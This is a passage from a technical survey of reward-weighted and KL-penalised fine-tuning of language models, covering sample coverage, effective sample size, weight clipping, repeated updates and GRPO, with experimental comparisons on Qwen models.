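Let $S$ be the set of stored responses and $\pi^*(S)$ the share of the target's probability that they cover. Let $\pi^*_S(y)=\pi^*(y)/\pi^*(S)$ be the target restricted to $S$. For any policy $\pi$ that produces only responses in $S$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)=\sum_{y\in S}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*_S(y)\,\pi^*(S)}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*_S)+\log\frac{1}{\pi^*(S)}.$$

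The value identity implies that the policy scores $\beta$ times this KL below the optimum. This shortfall is smallest when the policy matches $\pi^*_S$, where it equals $\beta\log(1/\pi^*(S))$. Shu and colleagues prove this and conclude that more passes over the same samples cannot reduce the shortfall below this minimum.

Suppose the samples for the three-program prompt never include the fully working program. At $\beta=0.5$, the other two have 0.471 of the target's probability, so the best achievable score falls by $0.5\times\log(1/0.471)=0.376$, to $0.514-0.376=0.137$. This is well below the 0.35 that the reference policy scores without training.

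The formula must be applied carefully to language models, because eight long responses cover almost none of the target when we count exact strings. If they cover $10^{-30}$ of it, the loss at $\beta=0.2$ is 13.8, even though the reward only ranges from 0 to 1. A model that fitted its samples exactly would have memorised them, but training works because the model generalises from the stored responses to similar ones. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the samples include the right kind of response, such as a correct solution. Shu and colleagues accordingly limit the result to policies that produce only stored responses.

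If the pass rate is $p$, the chance that $N$ independent samples contain no success is $(1-p)^N$. With eight samples, this chance is 6% at a pass rate of 0.3 and 92% at a pass rate of 0.01. At the lower rate, you need 299 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success. If 12,000 prompts each have that lower pass rate, a bound from Shu and colleagues shows that about 1,240 samples per prompt is enough for a 95% chance of at least one success on every prompt.

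### Effective sample size

Even when the samples include a success, a few samples may carry most of the weight. With a pass rate of 0.01 and $\beta=0.2$, a success has weight $e^5=148$ and a failure has weight 1, so the mean weight is $Z=2.47$. Dividing by $Z$ gives weights of 60 and 0.40, so the target's pass rate is $0.01\times60=0.60$.

The usual measure of how unequal the weights are is Kish's effective sample size,

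$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_n w_n\big)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}.$$

The ESS equals $N$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models with stale samples, explains that the gradient is roughly as noisy as one computed from a batch of that many equally weighted samples. For large $N$, the ESS approaches $N/C$, where $C=\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$ is the second moment of the weights after scaling them to average 1. In the example, $C=0.01\times60^2+0.99\times0.40^2\approx36$, so 100 samples have an ESS of about 3.

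The second moment is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the target from the sampler. With 0-or-1 rewards it depends only on the pass rate $p$ and the target's success probability $s$:

$$C=\frac{s^2}{p}+\frac{(1-s)^2}{1-p}.$$

Lowering the temperature raises $s$, and for a small $p$ the first term then grows quickly. At a pass rate of 0.01:

| $\beta$ | Target's success probability | Second moment $C$ | Effective size of 100 samples |
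|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 1.03 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 1.36 | 74 |
| 0.3 | 0.221 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 36 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 99 | 1.0 |

Lowering the temperature sharpens the target and makes it harder to estimate. The effective sample size falls toward $Np$, the expected number of successes, because failures get almost no weight at very low temperatures. At a pass rate of $p = 0.5$, it never falls below half the sample, so the problem is confined to hard prompts.

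Real weights can be far more unequal than this. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates learned treatment policies on a registry of stroke patients, reports an effective sample size of about 94 for 44,894 patients. That is 0.21% of the sample, far below a commonly recommended minimum of 10%.

The measure can also fail when the data are worst. If 100 samples in the example above contain no success, every weight is equal and the formula returns 100, its highest possible value, although the sample has missed 60% of the target. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) also warn against judging convergence by a variance computed from the samples themselves.

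Chatterjee and Diaconis also argue that the second moment often overestimates the number of samples needed. They prove that about $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,q))$ samples are necessary and sufficient, provided that the logarithms of the weights cluster around their mean under the target. Suppose a response is 200 independent two-way choices, and the sampler picks the first option 50% of the time while the target picks it 60% of the time. Their formulas give about 56 samples using KL and 2,550 using the second moment. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the difference to rare, very large weights, which dominate the second moment but affect the average logarithm much less.

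Pass-or-fail rewards don't meet the clustering condition well. In the example, the log-weights under the target are either 4.1 or $-0.9$. Going by the KL of 2.09, 8 samples should be enough, but 92% of the time they include no successes. For such rewards, $(1-p)^N$, the probability that $N$ samples include no successes, is the safer guide to how many samples are needed.

### Estimating the normaliser

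The constant $Z(x)$ is an average over all possible responses, so it too has to come from the samples:

$$\hat Z_N(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\exp\big(r(x,y_n)/\beta\big).$$

BOLT divides each prompt's weights by this estimate. An error in the estimate changes how much the prompt counts, but not the odds between its stored responses.

That is true of any one prompt, but the error depends on which responses the sampler produced. At a pass rate of 0.01 and $\beta=0.2$, eight samples usually contain only failures. Then $\hat Z_N=1$ and each failure gets a weight of 1 instead of 0.40, so BOLT trains on eight wrong answers as if they were ordinary examples. If there is one success, $\hat Z_N=19.4$, and the success gets a weight of 7.6 instead of 60. Averaged over many such prompts, successes receive 7% of the weight instead of the target 60%. With 100 samples per prompt, they receive 43%.

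Normalised weights average 1 within a prompt, so no weight can exceed the number of samples, $N$. With eight samples, for example, the maximum weight is 8. Because a model shares its parameters across prompts, training on many similar hard prompts probably has an effect closer to the 7% than the 60%.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes dividing by the sum over a whole batch, which has much less of this bias. A batch of 1,000 such prompts would contain about 80 successes and give them close to 60% of the weight. The drawback is that prompts no longer count equally.

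Other methods use the same estimate, in the form $\beta\log\hat Z_N$, as a baseline. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) notes that this baseline approaches the highest sampled reward in the group as $\beta$ goes to zero and the mean reward as $\beta$ grows. With rewards of 0 or 1, it depends on the samples only through the measured pass rate. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) shows that the baseline's error is at most $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ times the error in that pass rate. At $\beta=0.2$, this factor is 29, and measuring a pass rate of 0 instead of 0.01 lowers the baseline from 0.18 to 0.

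*DISA* (2026) measured the variance and bias of the estimate on about 500 mathematics prompts and chose eight samples because both had leveled off by that point. But it measured bias against an estimate from 32 samples, and at a pass rate of 0.01, 32 samples contain no success 72% of the time. When that happens, the two estimates agree but are both wrong, so this test can't justify using eight samples for hard prompts.

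### Clipping the weights

The simplest way to limit large weights is to cap them. Peng and colleagues do this in AWR because very large weights occasionally made the gradients explode. They use a temperature of 0.05 and a cap of 20, so every action with an advantage above $0.05\times\log20\approx0.15$ gets the same weight. Unless the advantages in the exponent are small, this makes the weighting closer to a filter than to an exponential.

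In the running example, capping the normalised weights at 20 reduces the weight of a success from 60 to 20. The target's success probability drops from 0.60 to 0.33, and the effective size of 100 samples rises from 2.8 to about 9. By the value identity, the new target scores 0.029 less than the optimum, which is about a sixth of the optimum's 0.171 improvement over the reference policy. The lower variance may justify this loss. Shu and colleagues derive the best weights that stay under a given cap and still average 1. With a cap of 20, even these weights could give successes a probability of at most $20\times0.01=20\%$ here.

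Capping the ratios can also stop a policy from improving at all. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives an example with 100 actions and a sampler that nearly always picks the same one. Policies that favour other actions have ratios above the cap, so the capped estimate understates their reward, and the policy that copies the sampler gets the highest estimate.

Experimental results differ on whether the bias or the variance matters more. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a language model to produce on its first attempt the kind of answer it writes after feedback. Dropping the importance ratio consistently gave better stability and final performance than using the full or clipped ratio. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* found the opposite in a small grid world, where unclipped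 ratios were the most accurate and tighter clipping made the results steadily worse.

Response length probably explains part of the difference, since ratios vary far more for long texts than for single moves in a grid. Dropping the ratio also changes the target from the model's first attempts to answers written after feedback. Those answers may be better to learn from, so the language-model result doesn't isolate the effect of variance.

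### Drawing more samples, or avoiding weights

Drawing more samples from the same policy adds no bias, but the number needed to see a success grows as $1/p$, where $p$ is the prompt's pass rate. Shu and colleagues propose giving each prompt enough samples to make a success likely, then distributing the rest in proportion to the standard deviation of $\exp(r/\beta)$. With 0-or-1 rewards, this standard deviation is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 gets about five times as many of the extra samples as one with a pass rate of 0.01.

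This rule follows from a bound that replaces each estimated normaliser with its smallest possible value. The relative error in the normaliser rescales a prompt's weights, and minimising that error reverses the ranking. At $\beta=0.2$, the harder prompt should then get about six times as many samples as the easier one.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) avoid exponentiated weights in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, observing that they necessarily reduce the effective sample size when many samples get very small weights. Their policy takes a desired return or advantage as an extra input and trains on all its data with equal weights, learning which actions lead to which results. They then set that input to a high value to get good actions. On standard control tasks, the version conditioned on advantages did better than TRPO and at least as well as PPO, but both versions improved substantially when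 they added exponentiated weights. The smaller effective sample size caused no visible problem there. The method also still needs coverage, since conditioning on a return higher than any in the data relies on generalisation.

### Experiments with stored samples

The comparison of BOLT with raw-reward weights in the previous section is part of a larger set of experiments on Qwen models, a family of openly available language models. Shu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by adjusting a small set of added parameters, then tested it on grade-school math problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. GRPO, an online method, generates new responses throughout training and scores them against one another.

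| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Hours | MATH accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.72 | – | 55.80 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.40 | 2.9 | 57.26 | 5.9 |
| VAR | 88.64 | 6.5 | 60.17 | 12.8 |
| Raw-reward weights | 89.23 | 7.0 | 58.36 | 14.3 |
| GRPO | 90.01 | 45.4 | 61.37 | 55.7 |
| BOLT | 90.67 | 6.8 | 61.96 | 13.8 |

Only the raw-reward run trains on the same kind of samples as BOLT, but its prompt weights differ from BOLT's as well as its target. Supervised fine-tuning and VAR train on demonstrations, so differences between their results and BOLT's also reflect the different data.

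These figures all come from single runs. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so each score near 90% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, before counting variation between training runs. BOLT's lead over GRPO on this test is 0.66 points, or about nine questions. The results are consistent with BOLT matching GRPO, but they don't show that BOLT is better.

The difference in time is much larger. BOLT took 85% less time than GRPO on GSM8K and 75% less on MATH, and its peak memory use was 31% and 18% lower. These reductions apply only to the optimisation stage. BOLT generates and scores its samples before that stage begins, so the times don't measure the total computation each method needs.

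After the GSM8K training, Shu and colleagues also tested for forgetting on four unrelated benchmarks. BOLT lost 0.2 points on PIQA and 0.3 on Winogrande, while supervised fine-tuning lost 0.9 and 2.1. BOLT's other two scores changed by less than 0.7 points. This fits the idea that training on a model's own responses keeps it close to where it started, though each method was again run only once.

A further set of runs compared one-shot BOLT, which uses a single fixed set of samples, with a refreshed version that repeatedly draws new samples from the improved model. HumanEval is a programming benchmark. Each cell gives the best recorded accuracy, then the last:

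| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | One-shot BOLT | Refreshed BOLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 48.29 | 53.17 / 53.17 | 54.44 / 51.78 | 55.46 / 54.24 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 87.72 | 90.01 / 90.01 | 90.67 / 90.67 | 91.69 / 91.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 92.03 | 93.81 / 93.23 | 95.12 / 92.04 | 96.39 / 94.37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, HumanEval | 89.39 | 90.75 / 90.39 | 92.39 / 91.96 | 94.13 / 94.13 |

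Shu and colleagues emphasise the best checkpoints, where one-shot BOLT beats GRPO in every comparison, but its results are less favourable at the last checkpoints. On GSM8K, the 9-billion-parameter model lost its entire gain between steps 16,000 and 24,000, and both it and the smallest model finished below GRPO. The decline looks like overfitting to the stored responses, as expected from the coverage argument. A practitioner would need separate validation data to know when to stop training.

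The smallest model also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. A separate BOLT run on a single GPU peaked at 52.92, 1.5 points below the main run and slightly below GRPO. The gap between the two BOLT runs is therefore larger than BOLT's lead over GRPO on that model, although the separate run stopped after 4,000 steps and may have used different settings.

Refreshed sampling had the highest best score and the highest last score in all four comparisons. This is the most consistent pattern in the data, and it is what we would expect if a fixed set of samples limits training. However, the refreshed runs used additional samples, and no one-shot run used as many. Shu and colleagues also didn't record the effective sample size or how often the samples contained a success, and they used one main temperature throughout. The experiments therefore don't establish whether the gain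 came from better coverage or from more data.

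## Repeating the update: moving, fixed and mixed sampling policies

Refreshed sampling gave the best scores in the Qwen experiments. It supplies better data, but it also changes the target policy if the weights stay the same. Repeated training can therefore end up far from the target of a single round.

### How the tilt accumulates

Suppose each round samples from the policy that the previous round produced, weights by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and fits the target exactly. The first round multiplies the starting policy $\pi_0$ by the weight, the second round multiplies the result by the same weight again, and so on. After $K$ rounds,

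$$\pi_K(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{C_K(x)},$$

where $C_K(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Shu and colleagues point out that this is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with $\pi_0$ as the reference and an effective temperature of $\beta/K$. As $K$ grows, the policy approaches the low-temperature limit, where only the best of the responses that $\pi_0$ can produce remain.

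The table follows the second sampler from the three-program example. This sampler starts at (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and $\beta=0.5$. The buffer in the last column holds the same number of samples from each policy, including the starting one.

| Rounds | Samples from the last policy | Penalty tied to the starting policy | Samples from all policies so far |
|---|---|---|---|
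| 1 | (0.739, 0.201, 0.061) | (0.739, 0.201, 0.061) | (0.739, 0.201, 0.061) |
| 2 | (0.426, 0.315, 0.259) | (0.739, 0.201, 0.061) | (0.555, 0.268, 0.177) |
| 3 | (0.133, 0.268, 0.598) | (0.739, 0.201, 0.061) | (0.396, 0.274, 0.330) |
| 5 | (0.004, 0.057, 0.939) | (0.739, 0.201, 0.061) | (0.212, 0.217, 0.571) |

A single round at $\beta=1/6$ has the same target as three rounds at $\beta=0.5$, but the target is much harder to estimate in one round. With 100 samples from the starting policy, the single round has an effective sample size of 2.7. The three smaller rounds, with 100 samples each, have effective sample sizes of 70, 54 and 60.

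Refreshing also makes the samples more likely to include a good response. Eight samples in each of three rounds have a 95% chance of including at least one fully working program, compared with 21% for 24 samples from the starting policy. Shu and colleagues prove that refreshing always helps in this way when the useful responses have some initial probability and score higher than all others by a fixed margin.

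Their proof assumes that each round is carried out exactly, which is a large assumption here. The first eight samples usually don't include the fully working program, and the update can then raise its probability only by generalising from the programs that were sampled. If the model doesn't generalise in this way, later rounds start from a worse sampler than the calculation assumes.

### Fixed references and replay buffers

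An objective with a KL penalty tied to the starting policy has one optimum, regardless of the number of training rounds. Samples from an updated policy $q$ can help estimate it, but their weights must be multiplied by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/q$. Once the policy reaches the optimum, the corrected weights are all equal (1.22 in the example), so further updates leave it unchanged. Without the correction, each new round of sampling shifts the policy further toward high-reward outputs.

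The extra rounds make the policy worse on the fixed objective. The third-round policy earns a mean reward of 0.73 but scores $-0.51$ after the penalty for leaving the starting policy, compared with 0.099 for the optimum and 0.055 for the untrained policy. Whether the extra rounds are an improvement depends on the purpose of the penalty. The reference should stay fixed if the penalty represents a real preference for staying close to the original model, but it can move if the penalty only keeps each step small enough to estimate.

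It is also possible to penalise distance from both policies, as Direct Advantage Regression does. Let $\alpha$ be the fixed reference's share of the total penalty $\beta$, and write the policy as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(a_k r)$, up to normalisation. Each exact round then gives

$$a_{k+1}=(1-\alpha)\,a_k+\frac{1}{\beta}.$$

The tilt $a_k$ converges to $1/(\alpha\beta)$, the optimum under the fixed penalty alone. The moving penalty limits the size of each step but does not change where the policy converges. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.5$, the limiting temperature is 0.25, and the policy converges to (0.426, 0.315, 0.259).

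A replay buffer slows the drift, and one that never discards samples slows it more each round because each new policy contributes a smaller share of the data. Once the fully working program dominates, sampling from the last policy divides the probability left on other programs by about 2.7 per round. With the full buffer, that probability falls only as roughly $K^{-0.63}$. A buffer that drops its oldest samples, such as the one in AWR, is between these two cases.

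We can also use a buffer without changing the target by weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the mixture. If the current policy supplied a fraction $s$ of the buffer, this ratio never exceeds $1/s$, because the mixture's probability is at least $s$ times the current policy's. This bound makes the correction much safer than one based on a single old policy. However, computing the mixture's probability requires evaluating or storing the probabilities of every policy that contributed.

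### Policy mirror descent

In optimisation theory, the moving version is called mirror descent. Each step maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for distance from the current point. When the point is a policy and the distance is a KL divergence, the result is the exponentiated update, with $1/\beta$ as the step size. In the one-step problem, expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the approximation is exact.

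The value identity gives a short proof of how fast the exact updates converge. After $K$ rounds, the policy is optimal for the penalised objective at temperature $\beta/K$, so it scores at least as well there as any other policy. One such policy is $\pi_0$ restricted to the best responses, which earns the highest reward $r^*$ and has a KL of $\log(1/\pi_0^*)$ from $\pi_0$, where $\pi_0^*$ is the starting probability of those responses. Since the penalty can only lower a score, the mean reward of $\pi_K$ is at least its score, and

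$$r^*-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_K}[r]\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{K}\log\frac{1}{\pi_0^*}.$$

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding bound averaged over prompts. The bound depends on the best response's starting probability only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as that response becomes rarer. In the example, the bound after five rounds is 0.46 and the actual gap is 0.03.

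In practice, each round's update is inexact, and its error carries over to later rounds. Shu and colleagues bound the average shortfall over all rounds by a sum that includes each round's error and the term $\Delta^2/(8\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the range of the rewards. This term doesn't shrink with more rounds (it stays at 0.25 when $\beta=0.5$ and $\Delta=1$), so the bound doesn't establish convergence at a fixed temperature.

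Huang and colleagues show that the final policy keeps the exact method's rate if every round's reverse KL from its target stays below a tolerance. This tolerance is very strict, at about $5\times10^{-7}$ when the best response starts at 1% probability and training runs for ten rounds. The condition is sufficient, and training may well tolerate larger errors. Weighted likelihood minimises the KL in the opposite direction, so a small training loss doesn't show that a round has met the condition.

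### Convergence with reward-proportional weights

If the weight is the reward itself, solving the one-step problem exactly for $K$ rounds gives a policy proportional to $\pi_0\,r^K$. The policy again concentrates on the best response, but how quickly it does so depends on the ratio of the rewards, whereas with exponentiated weights it depends on their difference.

Sequences of actions are harder to analyse because an action's value depends on what the policy does afterwards. Each round multiplies the action's probability by its expected return under the current policy, and that return changes as the policy improves. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the policy still converges to a global optimum. Their assumptions are strong:

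- every reward is positive;
- the starting policy gives every action some probability;
- the policy can represent any distribution;
- each update uses the exact expected returns.

With finitely many states and actions, the shortfall eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but with continuous actions it can shrink more slowly. Suppose an action is a number $a$ between $-1$ and $1$ with reward $1-a^2/2$. Starting from a uniform policy, $K$ rounds give approximately a normal distribution with variance $1/K$, so the shortfall is about $1/(2K)$.

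*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) drops two of these assumptions. Rewards can be zero, and the starting policy can omit some actions. The policy then converges to the best policy that uses only the actions it started with, provided that every non-terminal state has a positive expected return under the starting policy.

They also count the rounds explicitly. For one-step problems with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$ after

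$$K\ge\min\left\{\frac{1}{\log E}\log\frac{1-D}{D\,\varepsilon},\;\frac{\log(1/D)}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

rounds, where $D$ is the starting probability of the best actions and $E$ is the ratio of the best reward to the second best. For the earlier two-armed bandit, which needs about 230 rounds to come within 0.0001 of the better arm's success rate, the bound gives 461.

The result for longer problems is much weaker. An action can look poor early on because the policy plays badly after it. Its probability then falls relative to other actions and has to recover once later play improves. For discounted problems, where later rewards count for less, Brun and Sun prove a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^p$ rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, and with the best action in the worst state initially worth half the maximum, their formula gives $p\approx98$. This is an upper limit, from which we can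 probably infer little about typical behaviour. Together, the two papers show that the shortfall eventually shrinks geometrically, but they give no useful limit on how long that takes to begin.

These guarantees don't extend to every method that imitates successful runs. Kumar and colleagues' return-conditioned policies, for example, are trained to produce a requested outcome. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, prove that repeating this kind of training gives nearly optimal behaviour when the environment is close to deterministic. In more random environments, a tiny difference in the environment can abruptly change how often the policy reaches its goal. Reward-weighted regression avoids this problem in theory because it weights an action by its average return.

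### Several gradient steps per refresh

Practical training usually falls between the single gradient step of REINFORCE and the complete refit of EM. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study the whole range with a method called RE($S$), which freezes a copy of the policy as the sampler, takes $S$ gradient steps on reward-weighted samples from that copy, then replaces the copy with the new policy. When $S=1$, the method is ordinary REINFORCE.

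Their theory covers a bandit with positive rewards, one best action and unlimited samples. The policy has a separate parameter, or logit, for each action, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. With learning rate $\lambda$, a gradient step changes the logit of action $y$ by

$$\lambda\,\big[q(y)\,r(y)-\mu\,\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $q$ is the frozen sampler and $\mu$ is its mean reward. The change is zero when $\pi_\theta=q\,r/\mu$, which is the reward-weighted target. More steps per refresh therefore bring the policy closer to the target, and RE($S$) approaches EM as $S$ grows.

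Wang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best action for any fixed $S$, as long as the learning rate times the largest reward is below 4. The shortfall eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and no faster, where $t$ is the total number of gradient steps. The value of $S$ affects only how long it takes to reach this rate.

The reason is that a round starting with shortfall $d$ makes progress of order

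$$\min\{\lambda S d^2,\;d\}.$$

When $d$ is large, the policy gets close to its target before the round ends, and the remaining steps change it little. When $d$ is small, the round ends before the fit is complete, and $S$ steps with a frozen sampler achieve about as much as $S$ on-policy steps. The $1/t$ rate is consistent with the geometric rates above because those are per complete refit, and a complete refit takes more and more gradient steps as the policy becomes nearly deterministic.

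### Why a frozen sampler can help

A larger $S$ can also make learning much faster from a poor start. If the best of $m\ge3$ actions starts with a very small probability $p_0$, REINFORCE needs at least on the order of $p_0^{-(m-1)}$ steps. With $S$ of order $1/p_0$, RE($S$) needs only on the order of $p_0^{-1}\log(1/p_0)$. For three actions and $p_0=0.001$, ignoring constants, REINFORCE needs at least a million steps and RE($S$) needs about 7,000.

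A simulation by Wang and colleagues shows why. Three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.89, and starting probabilities of 0.0005, 0.1 and 0.8995. In the first REINFORCE step, the logit of the second-best action rises 16 times as fast as that of the best action, because an action's logit changes in proportion to how often the policy chooses it. The mean reward goes up, but the best action becomes less likely relative to the second best. Training then stalls near a policy that always chooses the second-best action, because the best action is so rare there that it contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

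The reward-weighted target multiplies the odds of the best action against the second best by $1/0.9=1.11$, however rare the best action is. A round that runs long enough to approach this target achieves most of that gain. About 50 exact rounds make the two actions equally likely. If we could subtract 0.8 from every reward first, the odds would double each round and eight rounds would be enough.

In larger simulations with 10 and 100 actions, the best action earned a reward of 1, the second best 0.7 and the rest 0.3, and the best action started with a probability of 0.01 or 0.001. REINFORCE improved quickly, then stayed about 0.3 below the optimum for a long time, while RE(512) improved steadily and came close to the optimum. This benefit disappeared when the best action was already likely at the start. When its initial probability was 0.9, different values of $S$ gave nearly the same curve.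 In another test, where it was 0.7, larger values of $S$ fell behind at first and then caught up.

RE($S$) draws new samples from the frozen policy for every gradient step, so these results don't show that training should reuse a small batch many times. With 64 samples per step and $S=1{,}000$, a round at $p_0=0.001$ would include the best action about 64 times. A single batch of 64 would have a 94% chance of not including it, and repeated fitting would then lower its probability. The right $S$ depends on $p_0$, which is unknown in practice. Wang and colleagues leave limited samples, shared parameters and language models to future work. Their theory also assumes positive rewards, and stale samples with negative weights behave very differently.

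### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Huang and colleagues show that REINFORCE can stall in this way even when the best response starts out common. In their one-prompt problem, the starting model gives the best response a probability of at least 1/6. REINFORCE with exact gradients steadily raises the mean reward, yet the probability of the best response first falls to about $\exp(-1/\sqrt\varepsilon)$, up to a constant in the exponent, where $\varepsilon$ is the target shortfall. They call this coverage collapse. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. Drawing a few samples from the starting model and keeping the best would have solved the problem.

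If a KL penalty to the starting model is weak enough to allow nearly the highest reward, it has little effect until the best response has almost disappeared. The penalty itself keeps the policy away from the best response, so getting within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward requires a $\beta$ of order $\varepsilon$.

The remedy they analyse is to reset the reference policy repeatedly:

1. Make the current policy the reference.
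2. Train on the KL-penalised objective with a large $\beta$ until the policy is close to that round's target.
3. Repeat.

Each round can then use a strong penalty, which keeps the policy in a region where gradient steps work well, while successive resets still let it move far from its starting point. This procedure is approximate mirror descent. In a simulation on a similar problem, resetting every 100 steps avoided the long plateau, and the probability of the best response kept rising.

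Resetting the reference and refreshing the samples are separate steps. Huang and colleagues also consider a version that draws new samples at every gradient step but moves the reference only once per round, and their argument still holds. Fresh samples alone don't prevent the collapse, because the version of REINFORCE that fails is also fully on-policy.

For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, they prove that training with resets needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ steps, ignoring logarithms. This is far better than exponential growth as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, but the advantage at realistic accuracies is less clear. If we set every hidden constant to one, the exponential count is larger only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.006. The simulation is therefore better evidence of a practical benefit than the comparison of rates.

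Some language-model training already uses resets. Huang and colleagues cite ProRL, whose developers found that a penalty tied to a fixed reference could eventually dominate the loss and slow learning.

### Losing variety

A moving reference removes the limit on how far the policy can drift from the original model. It also makes reward errors more serious, because after $K$ rounds an error acts at temperature $\beta/K$. Five exact rounds at $\beta=0.5$ would raise the probability of the overrated one-in-a-million response in the earlier example as much as a single round at $\beta=0.1$.

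Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) study the loss of variety in image generators in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*. A flow-matching model turns random noise into an image by moving it along a learned velocity field. Computing the probability of an image takes a lot of computation, so they weight the regression loss for the velocities instead of a log-likelihood. The target is still proportional to the sampling distribution times the weight. After $N$ exact rounds on the model's own images, it is proportional to $q\,w^N$. If one image has the highest reward, the model eventually produces only that image.

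Their first experiment trained a model of handwritten digits to draw only even numbers. The reward was a classifier's probability that the digit was even minus its probability that it was odd. Without a penalty, the model ended up producing very similar images. The $q\,w^N$ formula doesn't fully explain this, because an ideal classifier would give all clear even digits the same reward, and exact rounds of the update would then keep those digits in the same proportions relative to one another.

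Two other effects probably contribute. First, small differences in the classifier's confidence accumulate over rounds. At $\beta=0.1$, an advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by only 1.11 per round, but by 148 after 50 rounds. Second, sampling a limited number of outputs reduces variety even when their rewards are equal. If each round refits the model exactly to $M$ equally weighted samples, the chance that two outputs differ is multiplied on average by $1-1/M$. With 100 samples per round, this chance halves after about 69 rounds.

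Fan and colleagues counter the collapse by penalising the squared difference between the new and pre-trained velocity fields. This difference bounds the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two models' output distributions, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Because the pre-trained model stays fixed, the pull towards it doesn't fade as training continues.

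They describe the penalty as another factor in the weight, one that lowers the probability of images where the two fields differ. That is only a rough description. If $\bar w$ is the average weight of the sampled images at a given point in the flow, and $c$ is the penalty's coefficient, the velocity that minimises the loss there is

$$v=\frac{\bar w\,v_{\mathrm{reward}}+c\,v_{\mathrm{pre}}}{\bar w+c}.$$

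Here $v_{\mathrm{reward}}$ is the velocity that the reward-weighted loss alone would give, and $v_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the pre-trained velocity, so the penalty blends the two. It also makes the result depend on the reward's zero point again. Adding 1 to every reward at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the weights by about 22,000, which weakens the penalty by the same factor relative to the reward-weighted loss unless training normalises the weights.

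In the digit experiment, raising the coefficient from 0 to 0.8 restored much of the variety while reducing the reward only slightly. The trade-off was clearer in a second experiment, which rewarded images that compress well. A stronger penalty kept the model closer to the original but lowered the final reward. Fan and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3, a large text-to-image model, to match its images to prompts. Without the penalty, RAFT, their own method and a third reward-based method each produced nearly identical images with high rewards. Adding the penalty prevented this collapse in all three.

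## Baselines computed from a group of samples

The usual baseline for REINFORCE is the policy's average reward on the prompt, which has to be estimated during training. Older methods train a second network, a value function, to predict it. Group methods draw $G$ responses to the same prompt and use the average of their rewards. Responses that score below the average get negative weights, so these methods have no target distribution in the earlier sense. We can still compare their average update with the gradient of expected reward.

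### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as a version of PPO without the value function. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It also has to make a prediction at every token, although the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO works as follows:

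1. Draw responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to one prompt from the current policy, and keep a frozen copy of that policy as $q$.
2. Score them to get rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$.
3. Give every token of response $i$ the same advantage, $\hat A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/s$.
4. Update the policy to increase

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big].$$

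Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $q$. Clipping limits the effect of stale samples. The last term estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy. If $u$ is the token's reference probability divided by its current probability, then $k_{i,t}=u-\log u-1$, which is never negative.

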